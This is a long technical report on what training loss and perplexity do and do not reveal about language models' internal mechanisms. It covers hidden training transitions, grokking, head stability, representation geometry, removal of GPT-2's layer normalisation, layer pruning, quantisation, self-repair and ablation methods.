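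The English experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After filtering, 26 directions remained, and 22 of them had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster contained cases where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename something ("my brother, a doctor") moved opposite to the loss on similar noun phrases in lists. Several of these direction-specific loss curves dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss curves for the same tokens stayed smooth.

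The English results are better evidence about language than the addition task, but they are harder to check. The researchers knew which tokens in the addition task involved a carry, whereas for English they read the examples nearest the centre of each cluster and chose a label that fitted. They didn't run ablations to confirm that a direction carries the skill its label names. Finding the directions takes a lot of compute and needs frequent checkpoints, so the results so far come only from small models.

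### Two transitions inside one visible drop

A single drop in the loss curve can also reflect more than one change in the model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run, and they found two separate changes within that drop.

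The first change was internal, as some attention heads began to focus on grammatical neighbours. In "She repaired the old clock", the neighbours of "clock" include "repaired" and "old". Chen and colleagues measured this by reading a grammatical analysis off the attention weights and counting the words it linked correctly. The count rose sharply at the start of the drop in loss, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The second change was in behaviour, as the model began to score grammatical sentences higher than nearly identical ungrammatical ones on the BLiMP test.

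The attention pattern appeared before the grammatical ability, which suggests that it made the ability possible, but the model might have developed both for some other reason. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatical neighbours, and the model never made the jump in grammatical ability. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, although the penalty may have done other damage, since a word's grammatical neighbours help predict it in many ways.

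Rewarding the grammatical attention pattern during training lowered the loss early on but produced a worse model later. At 100,000 steps, a model trained with the pattern suppressed for only the first 3,000 steps was better than one trained normally, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern competes with some other useful strategy, which the model learns sooner when it can't rely on grammatical attention. An ordinary training curve doesn't show this competition.

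### A mechanism that forms without a jump in accuracy

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a toy problem that a model cannot solve by copying. A small transformer with two attention layers sees four items, each followed by a label, and must then label a fifth. The labels come from one of three tasks, each of which assigns labels to items differently, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

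With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, each with a matching drop in loss.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30–40% | The fifth item only |
| Second | About 75% | The fifth item and the labels in the examples |
| Third | 100% | Each example's item together with its label |

By the second phase, the model has memorised which labels an item can have. It ignores which label goes with which item in the examples, yet it does much better than in the first phase. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks, K items and K labels, where no two items share a label within a task. The model sees four labelled examples and must label a fifth item, which has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. This happens in 4/(K − 1) of cases.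 The model guesses in the rest, so its accuracy should be 0.5 + 2/(K − 1), or 79% with 8 items. Models restricted to the second phase's attention pattern matched this prediction almost exactly.

With two heads per layer, the jumps disappeared and accuracy rose smoothly. One head ended up not using the examples, while the other used them fully. Yet around step 30,000, the attention of the head that would come to use the examples shifted clearly to the label-only pattern of the middle phase. Minegishi and colleagues call this hidden circuit emergence, where "circuit" means what this report calls a mechanism. They suggest that large language models may go through similar changes while their loss falls smoothly.

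The evidence for that extension is thin. The researchers looked for the same patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on a sentiment task. As in the toy model, early layers tended to link each example to its label, and later layers attended to the labels. But the researchers had only the finished model, so they couldn't tell whether the patterns had formed abruptly.

### Grokking and progress measures

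A curve can also change abruptly while the model's internals change gradually. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on small sets of algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The model soon fitted its training problems almost perfectly but failed on problems it had not seen. Long after the training loss had levelled off, its accuracy on these unseen problems rose sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

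Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer that had grokked this kind of addition represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. They used this finding to build progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed before it shows in the results. One measure is the loss computed using only the part of the output that comes from the rotations. Another is the loss on the training problems with that part removed, which rises as the model comes to depend on the rotations. Both changed gradually while held-out performance was still poor, so the mechanism had been forming long before the apparent jump.

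Researchers can build progress measures of this kind only after they understand the finished mechanism, which has been possible mainly for toy tasks. Grokking experiments also repeat a small training set hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a model in pretraining sees most text about once. The loss on each new pretraining batch therefore already measures performance on unseen text, and there is no obvious period when the model has memorised its training data but does not yet generalise.

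Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim to have found a local version of grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten checkpoints and counted a training text as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist questions. They grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them reliably, then paired the most similar groups of texts and questions. In the mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

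Part of this pattern follows from how the questions were grouped. If researchers group the questions that a model starts to answer reliably at a given checkpoint, accuracy on the group must rise by then. The texts and questions were also paired by similarity, which doesn't show that learning the texts led to the answers. The overall loss was not flat, because the model was still learning other texts, and those could have taught it what it needed to answer the questions.

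In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which experts process each token at each layer, and this sequence of experts is the token's path. Li and colleagues compared the paths of texts that already counted as memorised. As training continued, paths for different texts became more alike, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both trends correlated strongly with benchmark scores measured after instruction training. So a model can go on changing how it processes a text after its loss on that text has settled. But many quantities rise or fall steadily during training, so a correlation over ten checkpoints of one model is weak evidence that these trends produce generalisation.

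### Equal runs with different heads

If a model can change internally without a change in loss, separate training runs can also reach the same loss with different internal parts. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models with up to 124 million parameters. They repeated training 50 times for most variants and five times for the largest, changing only the random seed.

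The study compared two runs by giving both models the same prompts and recording each head's attention weights. It matched every head in one model to the head in the same layer of the other whose attention weights had the highest cosine similarity to its own. A head's stability is its average similarity to its best match in each of the other runs. In an eight-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the last layer. The dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts.

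Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which handles the penalty on large weights differently, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models but hardly changed the perplexity. A choice that barely affects loss can therefore affect whether another laboratory would find the same heads. The unstable heads also contributed to the models' predictions. Ablating them tended to raise perplexity more, relative to ablating other heads in the same layer, in later layers than in earlier ones, though these correlations were small and noisy.

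Two heads that attend to the same tokens may pass on different information, so a good match doesn't prove that they have the same functional role. Taking the best match also raises every score. Bali and colleagues report that the running vectors to which the heads add their outputs were more stable than the heads, but they measured the two differently, so the scores are hard to compare.

Whether models appear similar also depends on what researchers compare. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared ten models of different designs and sizes through a geometry based on their outputs, and found an average rank agreement of 0.88. Models trained to predict similar text should produce similar outputs, even if they compute them differently. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) instead mapped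 the fifth-layer vectors of runs that differed only by seed. The maps became markedly different early in pretraining and stayed different.

### Geometry that changes while the loss falls

Researchers can treat a model's vectors as a cloud of points and track its shape during training. One common measure is effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads. Effective rank is near 1 if all the vectors lie close to one line. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked this measure and a related one in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The cloud collapsed, expanded and then became more compressed, while the loss fell almost without interruption. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse and recovery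 in Pythia, with the collapse starting at the output layer and spreading inward.

Researchers can also check whether the cloud is arranged in a way that suits prediction. The matrix that turns the final vector into logits responds more to some directions than to others, so they can measure how well the vectors line up with the directions it responds to most. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, a paper from May 2026, measured this alignment in seven Pythia models and three models from other families. In all ten, the alignment was far stronger than chance in the middle of the network. In models whose vectors have at most 1,024 entries, which in Pythia means up to 410 million parameters, the late layers gradually lost this alignment even as the loss kept improving. Models whose vectors have at least 2,048 entries kept it throughout.

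The small models still had the structure useful for prediction, but a few dominant directions masked it because they had moved away from the directions that the output matrix uses. When the researchers removed the dominant directions, the alignment returned. They attribute the difference between small and large models to the smaller models' limited capacity. This is a reason for caution about studying small models as stand-ins for large ones, since neither the loss curve nor measures such as effective rank revealed the difference.

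It also shows that large directions can strongly affect a measure of geometry while mattering little for the predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found the converse in ten models. Changes to the final vector in the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but changed the loss several times as much. These directions carry much of the difference between the most likely tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", so a small shift there can change which one the model predicts.

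### When a hidden transition depends on the measure

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that strict scores produce many of the sudden jumps in test results. The same objection applies to measures of a model's interior. If the attention scores of eight heads rise steadily together from 0.2 to 0.9, a researcher who counts the heads above 0.8 will see a jump from none to eight. Plotting training steps on a logarithmic scale compresses late changes, which can make them look abrupt. A method that searches thousands of curves for sharp bends will also find some by chance.

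Some measures of a model's internals respond to changes that can't affect its predictions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that in three large models, the rows of the output matrix, one for each token, shared an offset that grew during training. This offset dominated the usual measures of the matrix's geometry, but it adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the offset.

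A transition is more credible if it survives a change of measure. Chen and colleagues still found theirs when they used continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong grading, and when they plotted results against the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps. A transition should also recur when researchers repeat the training with other seeds, and the parts of the model that changed should affect its performance. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models separate the senses of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, performance and the attention of two heads to the first word both shifted sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000. Ablating the heads they had identified made the model worse at telling the senses apart, and they repeated their analysis of its development across all the available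 seeds. But the heads proved only partly reliable when the researchers put "kind of" between the two words or used a verb as the clue, so they had evidently learned something narrower than telling senses apart.

Ablation can show that a trained model uses a component, but testing whether the model needed that component to learn requires changing the training. Suppressing the attention pattern during BERT's training blocked the grammatical ability, whereas few-shot learning still developed when Şahin and colleagues discouraged copying during training.

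## What happens to the loss when parts of a model are removed or altered

Researchers usually test whether a trained model needs a part by removing it and measuring how much the loss rises. A small rise doesn't always mean that the part does little, because a model can lose a working mechanism, or some of its ability with numbers, while its loss on ordinary text rises by a few hundredths of a nat. Nor does a large rise always mean that the part does something important. When removing a single weight ruins a model, the size of the damage doesn't show what the weight was for.

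### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

GPT-2 uses a version of normalisation called layer normalisation. For a vector x whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are learned scales and offsets. Because σ differs from token to token, the effect of each part of the model depends on everything else in the vector. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced σ with its average over a batch of text, so that the model divides every token's vector by the same amount.

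They did this in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Holding σ constant everywhere at once broke the models irreversibly, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and trained the model briefly on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, before changing the next. They began with the steps before the feed-forward networks, then changed those before the attention heads and finally the one before the logits. An extra term in the training loss pushed the model to keep σ similar at all positions. As a control, they trained copies of the original models for the same number of training steps with normalisation in place.

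The table gives losses in nats. All columns but the last are for held-out OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Control | Without normalisation | Gap to control | Gap to control on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.127 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 127.8 |

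Removing normalisation from GPT-2 raised the loss on OpenWebText by between 0.014 and 0.067 nats, compared with a control that was also trained further but kept normalisation. This raises perplexity by about 1.5% to 7%, and training for longer didn't close the gap. Every model without normalisation still beat the original GPT-2 on this text, because the extra training on web pages helped more than the removal hurt. The removal would have looked like an improvement without the control.

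### Whether normalisation was doing anything

Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". They mean its role in the finished model, since they accept that it stabilises training.

The small gap supports the narrower claim that GPT-2 can learn to predict almost as well without normalisation. The original models did rely on it, since fixing σ everywhere at once destroyed them. The training between steps gave the other parts of the model time to adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector of the first token in a text grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens, and normalisation brings it back to a standard size before each layer uses it. In the version without normalisation, the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Other weights now do part of what normalisation did.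 The extra training term encouraged this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the term.

The removal also disabled a mechanism that adjusts the model's confidence. Some neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward network have large output weights but directly change all the logits by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax probabilities. Researchers call them confidence neurons because they can still change the model's confidence through normalisation. Such a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. This makes the total vector longer, so normalisation shrinks its other components and the logits move closer together.

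Suppose the useful part of the final vector has length 3 and puts the best token's logit 3 nats above that of its only rival. The model then gives the best token a probability of 95%. A confidence neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the useful part, so the total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation then shrinks the useful part to three fifths of its former size, which reduces the gap between the logits to 1.8 nats and the probability to 86%. If the model divides by a fixed number instead, the gap stays at 3 nats and the neuron has no effect.

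Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average. In the original model, this reduced the entropy of the predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, neither changed. The neurons in that version still had large weights that pointed in much the same directions, so a search based on the weights alone would still have found them. They lost their role because it depended on another part of the model.

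The version without normalisation was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The disabled neurons explain only part of the difference between the models. In GPT-2 Small, ablating them in the control model brought its entropy to that of the version without normalisation, but the two losses still differed by about 0.06 nats.

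### Three sequences and a mean loss of 130

On the Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130.2 nats (a perplexity of about 10⁵⁶), compared with 2.5 nats for the control. Its median loss per token was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused the difference. They contained tabs, page breaks or line breaks in combinations that don't occur in OpenWebText. One was computer code indented with tabs. After these characters, the losses on single tokens rose to hundreds of thousands of nats, with a maximum of about 5 million. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with characters that don't occur in OpenWebText, the gap to the control was only 0.017 nats.

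The mean loss made the model look ruined, even though the median had barely changed. Averaging usually hides rare failures, such as the 9.2-nat loss on the one flipped bit in the copying example. Here the failures were so extreme that they dominated the mean despite ten million other tokens.

These rare, enormous errors also count against the claim that normalisation has no substantial role. Normalisation gives the final vector a standard size, which limits how large the logits can get. If every logit lies between −M and M, the loss on a token can't exceed 2M plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A fixed divisor sets no such limit, so an unusually long vector produces unusually large logits. Protection against such errors is a real function, even though it is almost never needed on ordinary web pages. However, the other three sizes of GPT-2 had no comparable failure on the Pile, and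 using more varied text during the removal might have prevented this one.

### Removing whole layers

Each layer adds an update to the vectors, so researchers can remove a layer by leaving out its update. Several groups, including Andrey Gromov and colleagues in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), have found that removing deeper layers does little harm to a model's performance.

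How much a model appears to depend on a given layer varies with how researchers score it. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in three ways. Two of the tests used likelihood, the probability that the model gives to answers supplied by the evaluator, and on these only the first few layers mattered much. In the third test, the model had to write its answer, and removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops.

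Likelihood in this study is the probability of test answers, not the loss on ordinary text, but neither measure requires the model to continue from its own mistakes. When the model writes out an answer, small errors add up over many tokens, as in the earlier example of a task that requires 30 correct tokens in a row. Removing a layer can therefore ruin a written solution without changing the model's choice among given answers.

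The model also has to write out its working on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Removing any one of certain layers from Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered its accuracy on these problems, in some cases by 50 percentage points or more. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on middle and deep layers, while knowledge and retrieval depend on early ones. On a test of looking up stored pairs, removing one of the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by up to 80 points, while removing a later one had almost no effect.

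The evidence about where reasoning takes place is weaker than the evidence that the score matters. Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, so removing it may damage any long answer, whether or not the answer involves reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B also fits the pattern less well. When it solved the math problems step by step, it was most sensitive to losing early and middle layers, and the deeper layers seemed mainly to stabilise the result.

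In *Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) permanently removed layers from Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B. The model has 52 layers, most of them either feed-forward networks or Mamba layers, which are recurrent. They ranked the layers by how much removing each one changed the model's output probabilities, then removed between 4 and 26 of the lowest-ranked. They then trained each shortened model on 126 billion tokens to match the full model's probabilities, a method called distillation.

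Scores on tests of core knowledge stayed about the same, but scores in math and programming fell substantially, especially once fewer than 44 layers remained. In this case, the loss did reflect some damage. After a shorter round of distillation, a 26-layer model had a loss of 1.533 nats, while a model of equal size with all 52 layers, each narrower, had a loss of 1.380. But the 0.15-nat difference doesn't show that the damage was in math and programming.

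Narrowing the layers produced a different pattern. After much more distillation, the final 4-billion-parameter model scored lower than the full model on GSM8K (69.6% against 77.9%) and MMLU (68.1% against 72.7%), but slightly higher on HumanEval, a programming test (59.8% against 57.3%). The text used for distillation may account for some of these differences.

### Perplexity as a check on compressed models

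Developers also shrink models without removing whole parts. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the vectors, with fewer bits, and fine-grained pruning sets many individual weights to zero. Developers often check the resulting model's perplexity because this requires no test questions. Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues warned in 2024 that pruning can leave perplexity nearly unchanged while seriously harming performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

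*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on ten financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and others were mostly numerical questions, such as calculating a figure from a company report. The table shows how many points the average scores fell.

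| Method | Perplexity | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rounding (4-bit) | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights set to zero) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (half the weights set to zero) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

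Ranking the compression methods by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by classification performance. On numerical questions, the perplexity ranking is wrong for GPTQ, which has better perplexity than AWQ but loses more than three times as many points. On FinQA, which requires calculations in several steps, the model compressed with GPTQ scored 36.9% and the one compressed with AWQ scored 45.8%.

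One misplaced method out of six is weak evidence that perplexity ranks methods badly. By the figures in the table, the rank correlation between perplexity and the points lost on numerical questions is still 0.83. GPTQ's low perplexity may also be partly due to the setup. GPTQ adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as before on a small sample of text, which here came from Wikipedia, like the text for the perplexity test. When Ye and colleagues gave GPTQ a sample of financial tasks instead, the model regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points.

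The clearer problem is that one number can't describe uneven damage. Pruning with Wanda reduced the average score from 65.4 to 46.5 on classification and from 62.7 to 21.9 on numerical questions. Much of the damage may be to the model's writing rather than its knowledge of finance. On questions that required a written answer, the uncompressed models typically reached the 2,048-token limit less than 4% of the time. The most damaged pruned model reached it about 45% of the time, usually because it repeated itself or became incoherent. Ye and colleagues scored classification by label probabilities, but the model had to write its answers to the numerical questions. The gap between the two kinds of task may therefore partly reflect the difference between likelihood and writing that Song and colleagues found.

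Uneven damage also affects vocabulary. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters in the compressed versions that people download to run on their own computers. For each of 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", they asked the models for sentences containing the word and, in a separate prompt, for its definition.

At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, models below 2 billion parameters could still use most of the words but could no longer define 20% to 67% of those they had defined correctly before. Before compression, the billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.0 correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it responded that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet produced a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

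The first prompt is easier, since it supplies the word and any use of it counts as a success. But the small models also lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and that comparison uses only one prompt. Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions.

Singh and colleagues measured perplexity for nine of the models at several levels of compression. Perplexity generally rose with the overall damage, but it was a poor predictor of how many definitions a particular model had lost. Under the strongest compression, one model lost 3.6% of the definitions and its perplexity rose by 44.7%, a 0.37-nat increase in loss. Another lost 43.6% of the definitions, but its perplexity rose by only slightly more, 47.6%, or 0.39 nats.

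This is less surprising given how rare the words are. The median word in the test occurs about 220 times in a billion words of English, so a text of a few hundred thousand words used to measure perplexity will usually not contain it. Perplexity can then reflect the loss of the word's meaning only through damage that also affects other words.

A model's internal features can degrade even while its perplexity improves. Duan (2026), cited by Singh and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma 2 2B's vectors down into features. Storing the weights with 7 bits slightly improved perplexity, but 18.7% of the active features degraded. Duan measured features, not abilities, so the model didn't necessarily get worse at anything.

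### Large rises that reveal no role

If removing or altering a part of a model raises the loss a lot, that part clearly mattered to the model, but the rise looks much the same whatever the part did. Taghibakhshi and colleagues cut different kinds of parts from Nemotron-H 8B and measured the loss before any retraining.

| What remained | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The full model | 1.168 |
| 16 of 32 attention heads per attention layer | 1.282 |
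| 112 of 128 heads per Mamba layer | 1.305 |
| 16,384 of 21,504 neurons per feed-forward layer | 1.364 |
| 96 of 128 heads per Mamba layer | 2.150 |
| 8,192 of 21,504 neurons per feed-forward layer | 2.281 |

Attention heads, Mamba heads and feed-forward neurons do very different jobs, but the loss did not show which kind had been removed. Removing some of each raised it by 0.11 to 0.20 nats in the three milder cases and by about 1 nat in the two harsher ones.

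The immediate rise in loss is also a poor guide to what the model can do without. Removing half its Mamba heads raised the model's loss to 9.04 nats, which is close to useless, yet a smaller model with the same number of Mamba heads reached 1.411 nats after distillation. Two rules for choosing which parts to remove left losses of 3.69 and 5.85 nats, but after distillation both models ended at 1.380.

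The most extreme case comes from *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity rose from single digits to hundreds or more, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from about 70% to 35%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Setting thousands of other unusually large weights to zero lowered accuracy by at most a few points.

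Yu and colleagues had to look inside the model to find out what this weight does, because the perplexity alone might suggest that it holds something like the model's knowledge of language. The weight is in an early feed-forward network, where it produces one exceptionally large number in the vector. Later layers pass this number on, and it stays about the same whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the". Restoring only the large number recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way.

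### Parts that cover for each other

A part can also be important even if removing it raises the loss only slightly, because later parts of the model may make up for its absence. This is called self-repair.

In a toy model that shows the problem, two heads, A and B, each compute the right answer and send a signal of strength 4. A later part passes on the larger of the two signals, which determines how far the right answer's logit is above the only alternative's.

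| Heads present | Signal passed on | Probability of the right answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| B only | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A only | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Removing either head alone leaves the loss unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both eliminates all the model's information about the answer. If B's signal had strength 3 instead of 4, removing A would raise the loss by only 0.03 nats, even though A supplies the whole signal in the intact model.

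In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John going to the shop, and identified attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only about 5%, as other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

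To measure self-repair, researchers compare a part's direct contribution to a logit with the fall in that logit after its removal:

share repaired = 1 − (actual fall in the logit / direct contribution)

If an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the right token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.6, the rest of the model has made up for 70% of the head's contribution. Tom McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair of roughly this size in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where they removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model that was answering factual questions. They suggest that later attention layers contribute more than before, and that late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, do so less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so self-repair can arise without it.

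Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this to ordinary text and to several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). When they removed single attention heads, the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the right token's logit rose above its original value.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that when a head is removed, the final normalisation can offset up to 30% of the head's direct effect. Suppose the final vector has length 10, and after normalisation the head contributes 2 to a logit and the other parts contribute 6. Without the head, the vector has length 9. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, so the contribution of the other parts rises to 6.67. The logit falls from 8 to 6.67, a drop of 1.33 instead of 2. Normalisation has therefore offset a third of the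 head's effect, even though the other parts' outputs did not change before normalisation.

Rescaling of this kind also makes direct contributions hard to calculate. A common shortcut is to estimate the effect of removing a head using the intact model's scale. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the shortcut's error averaged 49% of the size of the effect. In their version without normalisation, the error was zero.

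Many parts contribute little, so a small rise in loss after removing one isn't always a sign of self-repair, in which other parts compensate for the missing one. Removing parts in pairs or groups can distinguish the two cases, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has almost 500,000 pairs, and more than one part may be compensating.

### What takes the place of the missing part

The rise in loss also depends on what researchers substitute for a part's output. Suppose a head outputs 7 for English text and 5 for French text, and both languages are equally common. Later layers use this number to predict the language of the next word, and they give the right language a probability of 0.9, which results in a loss of 0.11 nats.

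Mean ablation replaces the output with 6. Later layers can no longer distinguish the languages, so they give each a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69 nats. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another randomly chosen text. Half the time, this indicates the wrong language, which then gets a probability of 0.9, and the average loss is 1.20 nats. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, a value that never occurred in training. The loss could then rise by any amount, and much of the rise might be unrelated to language.

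Resample ablation raises the loss more than mean ablation because it also gives the rest of the model misleading information. Zero ablation removes even what the part supplies on every text, which can be essential. For example, the super weight produces a large number that hardly varies between prompts, so replacing that number with its average should do little harm, even though setting the weight to zero destroys the model.

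If a head outputs only −1 or +1, replacing its output with the average of 0 gives later layers a value they never normally receive. The average also depends on which texts it is taken over. Yin and Steinhardt used prompts for the few-shot tasks, so their ablations of induction and function-vector heads left in place whatever a head does on all such prompts. To avoid this choice of texts, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024) using the constant that keeps the loss as low as possible. The remaining rise in loss then reflects only what no constant can supply.

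Baroni and colleagues in effect used mean ablation when they fixed σ at its average, and then trained GPT-2 to work with the fixed value. After this training, GPT-2 could almost work without normalisation. Testing it before the training would have shown that it can't, but that result would have applied only to the original model, not to what a model of that design can learn.

Researchers can also put information back. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) does this for models that store their vectors at lower precision. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features in a compressed vector, then leaves selected features alone, sets them to zero or restores their full-precision values. Whatever the autoencoder can't represent passes through unchanged, so restoring no features leaves the compressed vector exactly as it was. If restoring certain features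 lowers the loss, the improvement comes from those features and not from errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction.

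## What a change in perplexity can show about mechanism

Suppose a researcher scores a model on a text, alters one of the model's parts and scores it again on the same text. The change in loss is:

L_new − L_old = (1/N) × Σᵢ ln [ p_old(tᵢ) / p_new(tᵢ) ]

Here p_old(tᵢ) and p_new(tᵢ) are the model's probabilities for the actual token tᵢ before and after the alteration. If the loss changed, at least one term of the sum isn't zero, so the alteration must have changed some computation that affects the probability of the actual next token at one or more positions.

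A change in average loss or perplexity doesn't show which token positions were affected or which computation was responsible. A rise of 0.1 nats in average loss could come from slightly worse predictions at every token, or from an extra 10 nats at one token in a hundred. A change of zero shows even less, because the outputs may still have changed.

### Changes that cancel

Suppose a text contains equal numbers of sentences that begin "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet", and the model only has to predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. The model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 after both subjects. After an intervention, it gives "are" a probability of 0.8 after both.

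| | "The key" (correct: "is") | "The keys" (correct: "are") | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct verb before | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Probability of the correct verb after | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Loss before (nats) | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.916 |
| Loss after (nats) | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| Divergence between old and new outputs (nats) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The intervention reversed the model's preference between the two verbs in every sentence but left the average loss unchanged. The divergence, which compares the old and new probabilities of both verbs, is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats in each context.

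Outputs can also change when the loss stays the same at every position. For example, a model might give the correct token, "Tuesday", a probability of 0.5, "Monday" 0.4 and "Friday" 0.1. An intervention that swaps the probabilities of "Monday" and "Friday" doesn't affect the loss, because the loss depends only on the probability of "Tuesday". The KL divergence between the distributions before and after the swap is 0.42 nats.

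### Same outputs, different computation

Suppose one program decides whether a number is even by checking its last digit, and another divides the number by two and checks the remainder. They give the same answer for every number, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them, but examining how they work can.

A test can also miss differences in the outputs that appear only on text it doesn't contain.

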